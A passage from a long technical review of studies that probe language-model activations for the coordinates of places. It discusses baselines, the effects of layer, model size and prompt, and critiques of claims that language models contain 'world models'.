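The anchors in this example are like country signals, except that a place can match both Boston and Albany to some degree, while it is either in France or not. The conjecture therefore falls between separate membership signals and a smooth map. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest looking for a point in training when a model organises membership signals into a coherent geometry. The conjecture also fits the results for missing countries, because a probe that has seen no French places can't learn the coordinates of the French anchors and has to rely on coarser ones.

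They also conjectured that the model itself combines the anchors to represent absolute position, much as a linear probe does, and that larger models have more anchors and finer levels of detail, such as neighbourhoods within cities. Their experiments did not test these ideas directly.

Modell's state-sized functions look like one level of such a mesh. However, Modell's procedure favours functions that are close to zero in most places, so it tends to produce compact patches. It can recover a state only if the information is in the activations, but recovering one doesn't show that the model treats states as its basic units.

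Gurnee and Tegmark suggested using sparse autoencoders to find the anchors. These are networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation from just a few of them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied how sparse autoencoders handle continuous concepts such as temperature and colour. It showed that they can cover a smooth surface with local patches, with each direction in the dictionary responding to a small region. In practice, the study found a fragmented mixture in which many overlapping directions jointly covered the surface.

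This poses a difficulty for the mesh conjecture, although their study did not focus on geography. A sparse autoencoder could divide even a perfectly smooth map into patches, so finding patches with one would not show that the model itself has anchors.

### What they claimed about world models

The study drew a lot of attention on X, partly because of how its abstract described the findings. In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted the abstract as claiming that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". Marcus had little doubt about the results but sharply disagreed with that conclusion.

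Gurnee and Tegmark later toned the abstract down. In one revision, they reported "preliminary evidence" for a world model, meaning a compact and coherent model of the process that generates the training data, and concluded that language models have the "basic ingredients" of one. In the version published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, they removed both the word "preliminary" and the direct claim to have found evidence of a world model. They instead claimed evidence for "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world", and kept the phrase about basic ingredients.

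They also state that spatial and temporal representations aren't by themselves a dynamic causal world model. A model can represent Boston's location, for example, without being able to predict how a storm that closed the city's airport would affect flights.

In the paper's discussion section, Gurnee and Tegmark still make the bolder claim that predicting the next token is enough to learn "a literal map of the world", given a large enough model and enough data. Their experiment with countries left out of the probe's training data doesn't support "literal", because the probe could place a country correctly only after training on coordinates from that country.

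Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that the probes provide no direct evidence that the model uses the location information, but they consider the existence of individual neurons that respond to location very strong evidence that it does. They call for interventions as the natural next step. In preliminary experiments, however, the models had trouble answering basic questions about spatial relations without multistep reasoning, which makes it harder to trace how changing an activation affects an answer.

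## How decoded coordinates vary with layer, model size, prompt and language

Gurnee and Tegmark took their main scores from a single layer in each model, using English place names. They also varied the layer, model size and prompt wording, and later studies have added more model families, lower numerical precision and a little evidence about languages. A probe could be picking up a map, a set of country signals or clues in the spelling of names. These may respond differently to such changes, so the comparisons help to identify what it detects.

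### Depth

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes at every layer of three Llama-2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and six Pythia models (160 million to 6.9 billion). R² followed much the same pattern in all of them, rising smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levelling off.

Before the first layer, the last-token activation is just that token's embedding, and Barenholtz found that such embeddings predict coordinates about as well as static word embeddings. Once the early layers have combined the tokens of a name, the model can add what it has learned about the place, such as Fenway Park's team and city. Gurnee and Tegmark cite research on factual recall that found that multilayer perceptrons in the early and middle layers output information about a subject, typically at the last token of its name. They expect the same or similar components to build the representation of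 location, but didn't test this.

Some of the early rise may come from the spelling of place names. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the coordinates in Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets from spelling alone, by fitting standard regression methods to counts of every run of two to four characters in a name. This gave an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States. Spelling carries geographic information; many names ending in "-shire", for example, are in England. At the input, a probe has access only to the last token, but a few layers later it may have access to the whole name. Its score could therefore rise before the model has recalled any facts about the place. Running the same test on a network with random weights would show how large this effect is, because such a network also mixes tokens but has learned nothing about geography.

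The point where the curve levels off varies between studies. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, found that the best layer was generally the last. The two findings are compatible if the curve is nearly flat after the middle, since small differences would then determine which layer is best. The depth at which spatial representations appear may also depend on model size. In models trained on Manhattan routes, Beckmann and colleagues found representations of intersections at layers 27 to 40 in smaller models and at layers 11 to 18 in larger ones. They suggest that a narrower residual stream forces a model to spread the computation over more layers.

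### Size and training data

The table shows how R² grew with the size of Llama-2, next to Garg's scores from spelling.

| Places | Spelling alone | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |

Scores improve most with model size for New York, and Gurnee and Tegmark based their suggestion about maps of individual cities on this result. But predictions from spelling alone score higher there than those from the two smaller models, and the largest model's score falls within the 95% interval for spelling (0.29 to 0.37). Garg points out that many of the New York names contain a borough or a number. The larger model may preserve these clues better in its last-token activation, so the New York result is weak evidence that larger models have more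 detailed maps.

The other two rows are more convincing. Garg asks how much of the variation left over by spelling a probe accounts for, which is

$$\frac{R^2 - R^2_{\text{spelling}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{spelling}}}$$

if a perfect score of 1 is possible. Between the smallest and the largest Llama-2, this share grows from 69% to 77% for the world and from 63% to 75% for the United States. Larger models therefore do make more location information available to a linear probe, at least at these scales.

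Llama-2 also did much better than Pythia, even though the largest Pythia has nearly as many parameters as the smallest Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the amount of training text explains the gap, since Llama-2 learned from 2 trillion tokens and Pythia from 300 billion. Barenholtz found that Llama-2 also did better within countries, where the correlation for latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.20 for Pythia. However, the two families also differ in their training text and in how they split it into tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text. Probing one model at several points during its training would be a cleaner test.

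Godey and colleagues tested many more models on the world dataset. They put each name into the question "Where is X in the world?" and read the activation at the last token of the name. The models included next-token predictors (GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo, Pythia and Llama-2) and BERT-type models (BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3). Accuracy grew consistently with size in both groups, though the study gives no formula relating the two. Even tiny models produced recognisable maps of the world. Size wasn't the only factor, since the large version of BERT, with 336 million parameters, matched a Pythia model three times its size.

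Larger models have longer activations, which give a probe more weights to fit and could explain its better scores. Godey and colleagues tested this by joining each activation to a copy of itself, which doubles its length without adding information. The scores became slightly worse, so they concluded that length alone does not explain the improvement.

This control is weaker than it looks, because duplicating every number in the activation is equivalent to halving the ridge penalty. Ridge regression gives both copies of a number the same weight. If the original weight was *w*, each copy can take *w*/2 and the prediction stays the same, while the penalty falls from λ*w*² to 2λ(*w*/2)² = λ*w*²/2. Copying doesn't give the probe new directions to combine, as a genuinely longer activation would. It would be fairer to compare scores after reducing every model's activations to the same number of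 dimensions.

### Regional error as models grow

Looking at their maps, Godey and colleagues had the impression that larger models were catching up in the Southern Hemisphere. To check, they averaged the squared error of the predicted coordinates by country and by continent. In the Pythia models, the error fell on every continent as size increased, but the gap between continents did not shrink significantly. They then measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. For *N* countries with errors $x_i$, counting each pair once, it is

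$$G = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|}{N \sum_i x_i}$$

A coefficient of 0 means that all countries have the same error. The coefficient rose with model size for both countries and continents, and Godey and colleagues concluded that larger models are more geographically biased.

The Gini coefficient measures relative inequality, so it can rise even when the error falls in every country. If a small model has errors of 100 and 200 for two countries, and a large model has errors of 20 and 60, the error falls by 80 for the first country and by 140 for the second. But *G* rises from 0.17 to 0.25, because the second country's error is now three times the first's instead of twice. The finding shows that accuracy does not become more even across countries as models grow, but it does not show that places in countries with large errors become harder to locate.

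Godey and colleagues also looked for the source of the differences. They counted country names in 3.5 million samples from the Pile, the text used to train Pythia, and found 15 million matches. They counted countries because the names of smaller places are too ambiguous. The Swiss town of Fully, for instance, would match every "fully" in English text. Places in frequently named countries had somewhat smaller errors, although the correlation was mild and not significant for the smallest model. The population of a place was unrelated to its error. Southern places had larger errors, an effect that faded slowly as the models grew.

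The probe may cause part of the regional pattern. When activations contain imperfect information, ridge regression pulls its predictions towards the average position in the training data, which here leans towards English-speaking countries. Places far from that average then get large errors even if the model represents them as well as it represents other places. For Pythia with 1 billion parameters, accuracy was poor in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Oceania also lies next to the 180th meridian, where squared errors in degrees can become huge.

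### Words before the name

An ordinary language model processes a place name before any question that follows it, so Gurnee and Tegmark reasoned that training should favour an activation useful for any question. They tested this by changing the text before the name and measuring R² again. Asking for the latitude and longitude, or hinting that the place was in the United States or New York, made little or no difference. Writing the names in capitals lowered R². Putting ten random tokens before each name lowered it further, by an amount that surprised them.

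Capitals change how a tokenizer splits a name, so "FENWAY PARK" may become unfamiliar fragments that the early layers combine poorly. This fits the explanation of the layer curves. It also suggests that the probe depends on more than spelling, since capitalising a name doesn't change its spelling. But a probe can still learn clues such as "-SHIRE", so a fairly good score on capitalised names doesn't prove that the model has recognised the places.

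The effect of the random tokens is harder to interpret because each place name was given a different set of ten. A fixed question changes every activation in much the same way, so a probe fitted on activations with that question can learn to correct for it. Tokens that differ from place to place add variation unrelated to location. The drop could have occurred because the tokens were meaningless or only because they varied. Putting the same random tokens before every name, or a different meaningful sentence before each, could separate these explanations.

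Gurnee and Tegmark call the representations "robust to prompting variations" in their abstract and "fairly robust" in the body of the paper. The evidence supports robustness to a few fixed, relevant questions. Names in ordinary writing follow all kinds of text, so the random tokens are a more realistic test in that respect. Gurnee and Tegmark also appear to have fitted a new probe for each prompt. If so, their scores show that location remains decodable under each prompt, but not that it stays in the same directions of the activation. Fitting a probe on bare names and applying it to names inside sentences would directly test whether the directions stay the same.

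Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, got a different result for questions. They tested 29 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the 1,000 most populous municipalities in France. Each prompt was either the bare name, a question about where the city is, or a request for its coordinates, with the questions in both French and English. They fitted ridge regression on 100 of the cities and measured the distance errors on the other 900. Both kinds of question consistently gave better results than the bare name, and the request for coordinates usually gave the best.

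Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Decoupes and Guille's questions included the words "the city of", which matters for names such as Nice and Tours that are also ordinary words. They read only the final layer, where the model is about to predict the next token and the question may have more influence than in the middle layers. They also had 100 training examples, while Gurnee and Tegmark had tens of thousands, so anything that made location more prominent would have helped their probe more. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the claim that asking a question makes no difference should be limited to Gurnee and Tegmark's setup.

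### Lower precision and instruction tuning

Decoupes and Guille also tested quantisation, storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so storing weights in 4 bits rounds them coarsely and adds error to every calculation that uses them. This made the probes less accurate in every case. The loss was large enough to cancel the benefit of size, since 4-bit Llama models with 70 billion parameters and a 4-bit Qwen model with 72 billion did no better than 16-bit models with 7 or 14 billion, and sometimes worse.

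Decoupes and Guille could run the largest models only in 4-bit form, because at 16 bits they didn't fit on a single graphics card. Their advice to prefer a smaller unquantised model therefore rests on comparing models that differ in both size and precision. Among the models run at 16 bits, accuracy tended to increase with size, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used only one compression library, and methods that adjust the rounding more carefully might reduce accuracy less.

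Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to answer requests. Decoupes and Guille write in their summary that it generally harms geographic knowledge except in small models, but their probing results are more mixed. In the Llama family, probes did better on the base models than on the tuned ones. In the Mistral and Qwen families there was no significant difference, apart from one early Mistral model. They suggest that tuning may have diluted the geographic information in Llama or kept it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A nonlinear probe could help distinguish these explanations, but they leave that for future work.

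The exception for small models comes from a separate test in which models had to write out coordinates. A model was excluded if coordinates could not be extracted from more than a quarter of its answers. Among models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, only tuned ones passed. Tuning therefore helped small models answer in a usable form, but this doesn't show that it improved their knowledge of where French cities are.

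The newest model in that comparison dates from January 2025. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* probed three newer models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, at five layers each. The probes were small neural networks, and the inputs were Airbnb descriptions of locations within Los Angeles and London rather than place names. Training the models further on pairs of locations and descriptions lowered the probes' errors for all three. When the study grouped the models' activations from before this training by similarity and plotted the groups on a map, they were scattered almost at random. This agrees with the weak New York scores of 2023, but it doesn't show whether these models locate countries and cities better than Llama-2 did. No one seems to have published layer curves for place names in a model from 2026. Outside researchers can't produce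 them for the leading closed models because the developers don't release the weights.

### Names in other languages and scripts

Most of this evidence concerns English. Godey and colleagues tested two multilingual models, XLM-R and mGPT, and both did worse than comparable models, though mGPT only slightly. This surprised them because multilingual text should cover more of the world. But the names came from English Wikipedia, so the test measured how well these models handle English names and left out the languages in which they might have an advantage.

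In Decoupes and Guille's study, models usually gave better results when asked for coordinates in French than in English, with exceptions such as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Only the question around the place name changed language, so "La Rochelle" appeared unchanged in both versions.

*Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, a newsletter article about the 2023 findings, reports that in earlier studies the multilingual models mGPT and BLOOM, and versions of BERT in different languages, predicted coordinates well. A multilingual model could have learned a separate set of locations for each language, so good predictions in each language alone would not show that it has one shared set.

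*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) comes closer to testing whether languages share a representation. It traced which layers of the multilingual model Aya-23-35B mattered for recalling facts about cities, such as the capital of Canada, and found that they were similar across languages. The study also mixed activations for the same question in two languages, such as 70% Dutch and 30% English. Accuracy generally fell between that of the two languages, as one would expect if each activation were the sum of a part for the city and a part for the language. However, the study didn't probe for coordinates, and a model can share the fact that Ottawa is Canada's capital across languages without representing where Ottawa is.

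A direct test would fit a probe on English names and apply it, unchanged, to the same places in another script, such as "Москва" for Moscow. The distance between the two predicted positions would show how closely the languages agree. Letter patterns learned from English names would be useless in Cyrillic, so success would rule out spelling as the explanation. The test would also need many towns within one country, because a signal for Russia shared across languages could be enough to place Moscow in roughly the right area. No published study appears to have done this. The city list used in *More than Correlation* (2023) could supply the names, since it gives each one both in its original language and in plain ASCII characters.

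## How much word associations and country membership explain

A probe on Llama-2 locates places better than one could from the spelling of their names, but it might be doing little more than identifying each place's country. Barenholtz examined this possibility on the world places from the 2023 study, using two kinds of baseline. One kind uses static word embeddings, which contain associations between words but do no further processing. The other, the country-mean baseline, takes each place's country and predicts that country's average coordinates.

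### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A control baseline should differ from the language model only in the probe's input. Barenholtz kept the places, training-test split, ridge regression and scoring the same, but replaced each activation with the average of the static vectors for the words in the place's name.

Static embeddings have no vectors for words outside their vocabulary, and GloVe covered only 85% of the names. The places that a static method misses tend to be harder to predict. Llama-2's R² was about 0.70 on places that lacked a vector in one of the other baselines, compared with 0.90 on the rest. A fair comparison therefore has to score every method on only the places that all of them cover.

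Activations are also much longer than static vectors, with 4,096 numbers against 300, so a probe has more inputs to predict from. When Barenholtz reduced Llama-2's activations to 300 principal components, R² fell only from 0.88 to between 0.86 and 0.87, so length explains little of the model's advantage. But GloVe was trained on 6 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion, so a gap between them could just as easily come from the amount of text as from how a language model processes it.

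The choice of baseline also matters. Garg's predictions from spelling reached an R² of 0.61, about as high as the best of the averaged word vectors that Barenholtz tested, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because Garg also allowed nonlinear formulas. Still, a name's language may be predictable from the vector for "san" or "saint", much as it is from the letters, so some of what looks like knowledge of a place's associations may come from the name itself. Garg recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the probe's score and, if no single baseline is the obvious choice, reporting several that use progressively more information.

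### Two countries on a line

In a hypothetical example, two countries lie on a straight road, one with towns at kilometres 0, 2 and 4 and the other with towns at 100, 102 and 104. The table gives scores for three ways of predicting the towns' positions.

| Predictor | Predicted positions | R² | Within-country correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country averages | 2, 2, 2, 102, 102, 102 | 0.999 | 0 |
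| Towns in reverse order | 4, 2, 0, 104, 102, 100 | 0.996 | −1 |
| Countries 20 km out of place | 20, 22, 24, 80, 82, 84 | 0.840 | 1 |

For the country averages, the squared errors add up to 16, while the squared distances from the overall mean of 52 add up to 15,016. R² is therefore 1 − 16/15,016, or about 0.999, although the predictor can't order towns within a country. Reversing the order of the towns within both countries barely lowers R², and the predictor with a perfect layout inside each country has the lowest R² of all.

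The within-country correlation measures how well predictions track differences in position within countries, which R² does not isolate. It is the correlation between true and predicted positions after each country's average is subtracted from both. If the predictions are themselves country averages, the subtraction leaves only zeros and the correlation is undefined, but Barenholtz counts it as 0.

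In the world dataset, differences between countries account for nearly all the variation in location. A baseline that assigns each place its country's mean coordinates reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, while even the largest Llama-2 model reaches only 0.911.

The country baseline leaves only 3% or 4% of the variation to be explained by anything finer than countries, so a high R² on a world map is very weak evidence about positions within them. This doesn't show that Llama-2 has only country-level information, because the baseline is given the correct country, whereas Llama-2 has to infer it from the name.

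### Word vectors and entity vectors

Averaged static word vectors accounted for at least half of the variation in where places are, with an R² of 0.50 for GloVe, 0.56 for Word2Vec and 0.59 for fastText. In Barenholtz's replication, the smallest Llama-2 model reached 0.87 and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model reached 0.74.

Some of that gap could arise because word vectors blend together places that share a name. To separate such places, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own static vector. This entity vector is trained to predict the words around links to the article and the other articles that share a link with it. The table compares the methods on the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. Paired numbers are for latitude and longitude.

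| Representation | R² | Within-country correlation | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
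| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Barenholtz's conclusion that entity vectors match Pythia and close most of the remaining gap to Llama-2 holds for R² but not for median error in kilometres. Pythia's median error is less than half that of the entity vectors. Replacing averaged words with entity vectors closes 54% to 64% of the gap to Llama-2 in R², but only about 20% of the gap in median error.

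The two measures disagree because R² squares the errors. Missing every place by 2,400 km gives the same total squared error as missing half of them by 1,000 km and the other half by about 3,240 km. Pythia probably locates many places fairly well and a minority very badly, while the entity vectors locate nearly every place imprecisely. Pythia would be much more useful for finding a town.

The entity vectors also have two advantages over a language model. Each vector already represents a specific place, whereas Llama-2 is given only the name. The vectors are also trained on Wikipedia, which is the source of the place names and whose articles often link a town to its county, region and neighbours. Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison is unequal and presents the entity vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations can reproduce most of the probe's R² once something else has identified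 the place.

Within continents, the correlation for latitude was 0.80 for Llama-2, 0.64 for Pythia and 0.33 for GloVe. The country-mean baseline reached 0.92, so most of the models' success at this level could come from identifying countries. Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This erased all detail within countries, but R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The replacement also moved every place the probe had put in the wrong country to the right one, so the gain doesn't show that the detail was worthless.

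These findings all come from 2023 models. The largest one Barenholtz tested has 7 billion parameters, and newer models may have learned more about the layout of individual countries.

### Taking information out of the activations

Another way to find out what a probe relies on is to remove some information from the activations and fit a new probe to the remainder. Barenholtz used a linear formula to predict each activation from the place's averaged word vectors, then subtracted the prediction. This removed at most a third of the variation in the activations, but the probe lost most of its accuracy. Llama-2's R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, and Pythia's fell from 0.76 and 0.79 to between 0.20 and 0.29. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions, or repeating the procedure with other places' word vectors, made almost no difference.

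This result isn't enough to conclude that Llama-2's geography is mostly word association, because word vectors also contain information about countries. Subtracting whatever they predict therefore removes country information from the model too, whatever form it takes there. Barenholtz recognised this problem and ran a second test, removing everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country. R² dropped to 0.01 or less in both models.

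A collapse like this would happen whether the activations contained a map or only a set of country signals. Suppose the activations for the towns on the road contained their exact positions. Subtracting the country averages would leave −2, 0 and 2 for each country, and the best linear formula for predicting the original positions from these values would have an R² of 0.001.

The order of places within countries is more informative. If country information were removed, a perfect map would still preserve this order, but a representation containing only country signals would have nothing left. After this removal, a new probe on Llama-2 reached within-country correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe on the same places. The original probe minimised total squared error, which depends almost entirely on getting the country right,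 so using information about location within a country would have reduced its error only slightly.

Barenholtz writes that every representation orders places poorly within countries. This is true of the standard probe's predictions, but the activations contain a good deal more information about this order than the probe extracts.

Word vectors account for part of this extra information, but most of the ordering remained when Barenholtz also removed what they could predict beyond country membership. The correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 after removing a random part of the same size. Adding the word vectors to the full activations raised R² by at most 0.01, so they gave a probe almost nothing it couldn't get from the activations alone.

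The remaining order might still come from membership in smaller groups, such as states. The correlation pools all countries, and places in large ones, such as the United States and Australia, strongly affect it because they can lie thousands of kilometres from their country's average. A signal that identified only the state of each American place would put many of those places in roughly the right order. A state-mean baseline on the US dataset, which Barenholtz did not analyse, could test this.

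### Words that track longitude

To examine what a probe on word vectors could be picking up, Barenholtz took 15,923 common words, leaving out country names, other geographic terms and words that appear in several place names. For each word, he measured how similar its GloVe vector was to each place name's vector, then correlated these similarities with the places' coordinates.

British spellings such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred" were more similar to the names of eastern places. The names of American universities and cities, including "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim", were more similar to those of western places. This makes sense for a dataset from English Wikipedia, because Britain, India and Australia use British spelling and lie east of the United States. Words such as "mozambican", "australians" and "dengue" were at the southern end of the latitude scale. The northern end included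 "theorem", "xerox" and "caterpillar", which Barenholtz doesn't try to interpret.

Some of these correlations reached 0.45. The words are the most extreme of nearly 16,000, so they only illustrate what a probe could use. To get closer to what it does use, Barenholtz removed the directions associated with different categories of words from the place vectors and fitted the probe again. Removing country names lowered R² for latitude from 0.47 to about 0.38, roughly three times the loss from removing comparable random words. Removing words for north, south, east and west lowered R² no more than removing random words did. This fits the earlier finding that standard word vectors learn little from explicit statements of direction.

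Yet most of the accuracy remained in every case. The geographic signal is spread thinly over a large part of the vocabulary, so a researcher can't rule out word associations by deleting a few obvious clues.

### Leaving out a whole continent

Test places normally come from countries that also appear in the probe's training data. Barenholtz tried a harder test, training the probe without one continent at a time and then using it to locate places on that continent. The table gives the median errors in degrees of latitude and longitude.

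| Continent left out | GloVe | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 / 32.9 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
| Americas | 19.1 / 141.9 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
| Asia | 12.0 / 76.9 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 / 38.7 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 / 168.2 | 54.4 / 147.8 |
| None (random split) | 12 / 34 | 3 / 8 |

When the results were pooled over the five continents, R² was negative for every representation, meaning that all of them did worse than guessing the mean. R² for latitude and longitude was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2, −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the entity vectors.

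That mean, however, includes the places left out, which the probe never saw. In the road example, someone who knew only one country and guessed its average position for every town in the other would miss by about 100 km each time and score −3.0. Barenholtz's counts for each continent, combined with rough positions for the continents' centres, suggest that always guessing the average of the training places would score about −0.3 for latitude and −0.7 for longitude. Llama-2 therefore did about as well as this uninformed guess, or slightly better. The probe still failed to place a missing continent, though the negative scores make the failure look worse than it was.

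When the Americas were left out of the training data, hardly any of the remaining places had large negative longitudes, and the probe put American places around 150 degrees from where they belong. Its error was similar in size when Oceania was left out. Australian places share many names and associations with British and American ones, so a probe trained without Oceania may well put them towards the Atlantic.

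In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark reported results far better than chance for held-out countries. The main difference here is the size of the region left out of training. A probe trained without France can still learn from France's neighbours, but one trained without any of Europe has to extrapolate.

The measures also differ. Proximity error is already low when a prediction lands in the right part of the world, and it never exceeds 1, however far off the prediction is. R², by contrast, uses squared distances in degrees and has no lower limit. Gurnee and Tegmark did not leave out continents, and Barenholtz did not leave out single countries, so it is unclear from these studies how much each difference contributes.

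If the activations contained accurate coordinates along two straight directions, a linear probe trained on four continents should have located places on the fifth reasonably well. The probe's failure is good evidence against that kind of map, but weaker evidence against a curved one, such as the surface Modell found for US places, because a linear formula that fits one part of a curved surface may be badly wrong elsewhere.

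### Scrambled labels

Training the same probe on arbitrary labels is another standard way to check whether its success comes from the representation or from the probe's own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed this check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them word by word.

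They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real task was much less informative about ELMo.

Liétard and colleagues applied Hewitt and Liang's idea to geography by shuffling coordinates as a control, but shuffling works less well for a list of places. In Hewitt and Liang's task, the same words occur in both the training and the test data, so memorising them helps on the test. In a list of places, each city occurs only once. A probe that has memorised a random position for Lyon can't use it to guess a random position for Marseille, so it would fail however much it could memorise. Shuffling therefore gives a useful estimate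 of chance, but it doesn't measure how much a probe has memorised about countries.

A closer equivalent would be to train the probe on a false atlas that moves whole countries, such as France to the Pacific and Japan to Africa, but keeps each country's towns together. If the activations contained separate signals for each country, the probe would learn the false atlas about as well as the real one. If they contained a map, the probe should learn the real atlas much more easily. None of the studies discussed here reports this test on Llama-2 or a newer model.

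*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that tasks like Hewitt and Liang's may be fairly trivial and look nothing like natural language, because giving each word a fixed label removes the ambiguity of a real task. This objection matters less for a false atlas, which would rearrange the countries but leave it just as hard to identify the country from an ambiguous name.

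### Correlation and maps

Marcus raised a more basic objection within days of the 2023 study. In his view, "correlations aren't causal, semantic models", and finding that activations correlate with location doesn't show that they represent it. Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes, so discovering that the cities in each pair are close together doesn't require a large language model. He also pointed out that the published map put a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean.

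Ernest Davis, Marcus's co-author on a book about AI, suggested asking the model for the distance between a city that the map wrongly puts in the Atlantic and one that it places correctly. If the model used the map, its answer should reflect the wrong position. Davis was very confident that it wouldn't, and thought this would be evidence that the model wasn't using the map.

However, the probe may be why the cities appear in the Atlantic. If an activation for "Birmingham" fits the cities in England and Alabama equally well, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the midpoint of their coordinates, at about 43 degrees north and 44 degrees west, in the middle of the ocean. A model could give sensible distances for both cities even if the probe placed them there. Davis's test would show that the model doesn't use the positions the probe predicts, but the model might still use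 location information that the probe decodes badly.

Davis also noticed that longitude in the study runs from −180 to 180 without joining at the ends. The researchers chose that scale, so it doesn't show how the model represents longitude. However, their more flexible probe found little sign of a circular encoding.

Ruder had a milder complaint in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, where he called the result unsurprising. Word vectors had long solved analogies such as Paris − France + Italy = Rome, and Hovy and Purschke had learned continuous representations of German cities in 2018. He considered work like the 2023 study crucial but wanted it to draw on earlier research for its baselines and datasets. He wrote that researchers should compare recent models with their predecessors on established tasks, such as locating a website's users, to find out whether the newer models are more spatially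 aware. Barenholtz has since made the comparison with older word vectors, though not on that task.

That comparison shows that large models do much better than the older techniques. Marcus had written that it wasn't clear whether they did any better. Averaging the embeddings of a name's tokens as they enter Llama-2 gave an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, so most of the gain arises as the layers process the name, not from seeing all its tokens. Barenholtz accepts that the gain could reflect richer associations or something of a different kind.

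A model that learns from word associations may still form a map, just as a surveyor can build an accurate map from only a table of distances. If a model learned from millions of sentences that Dallas is close to Austin and far from Milwaukee, it might store those facts separately or combine them into an arrangement of positions. The source of the information doesn't show which happened. The misleading cases that Barenholtz proposes, such as a town in Texas with a French name and a French-speaking population, could help to tell these possibilities apart.

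## Why co-occurrence statistics produce a map, and what shape it has

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that co-occurrence counts of the right form lead static word embeddings to arrange places like a map, not just store separate facts about them. The paper derives the shape of the arrangement from the counts and compares it with what was found in embeddings and in a language model. The argument covers anything that lies along a continuum, including months and years, which were used for most of the tests.

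### From counts to vectors

The argument starts from a table with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. Each entry depends on a ratio, $\rho_{ij}$, which is how often words *i* and *j* appear near each other divided by how often they would do so by chance. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of this ratio. Karkada and colleagues use a close relative of it:

$$M_{ij} = 2\,\frac{\rho_{ij} - 1}{\rho_{ij} + 1} \approx \log \rho_{ij}$$

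If two words appear together twice as often as chance, *M* is 0.67 and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.69. The two measures differ much more at the extremes. For a pair that never appears together, the logarithm is minus infinity, while *M* is −2. Missing pairs, which were a problem in the early map-drawing studies, are therefore not a problem here.

Word2Vec never builds this table, but earlier work showed that its training has nearly the same effect as compressing the table using its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern, with one value per word, that the table only rescales when it multiplies it. The scaling factor is called the eigenvalue. The table is a sum of these patterns weighted by their eigenvalues, so the patterns with the largest eigenvalues account for most of it. An embedding with 300 numbers per word keeps the top 300 patterns. Each number is the word's value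 in one pattern times the square root of the absolute value of that pattern's eigenvalue.

Karkada and colleagues then assume that, among place names, *M* depends only on the distance between the places. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both places the same distance in the same direction doesn't change *M*. For example, the names of two towns 100 km apart would co-occur more often than chance by the same amount in Ohio as in Oregon.

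### Five towns on a road

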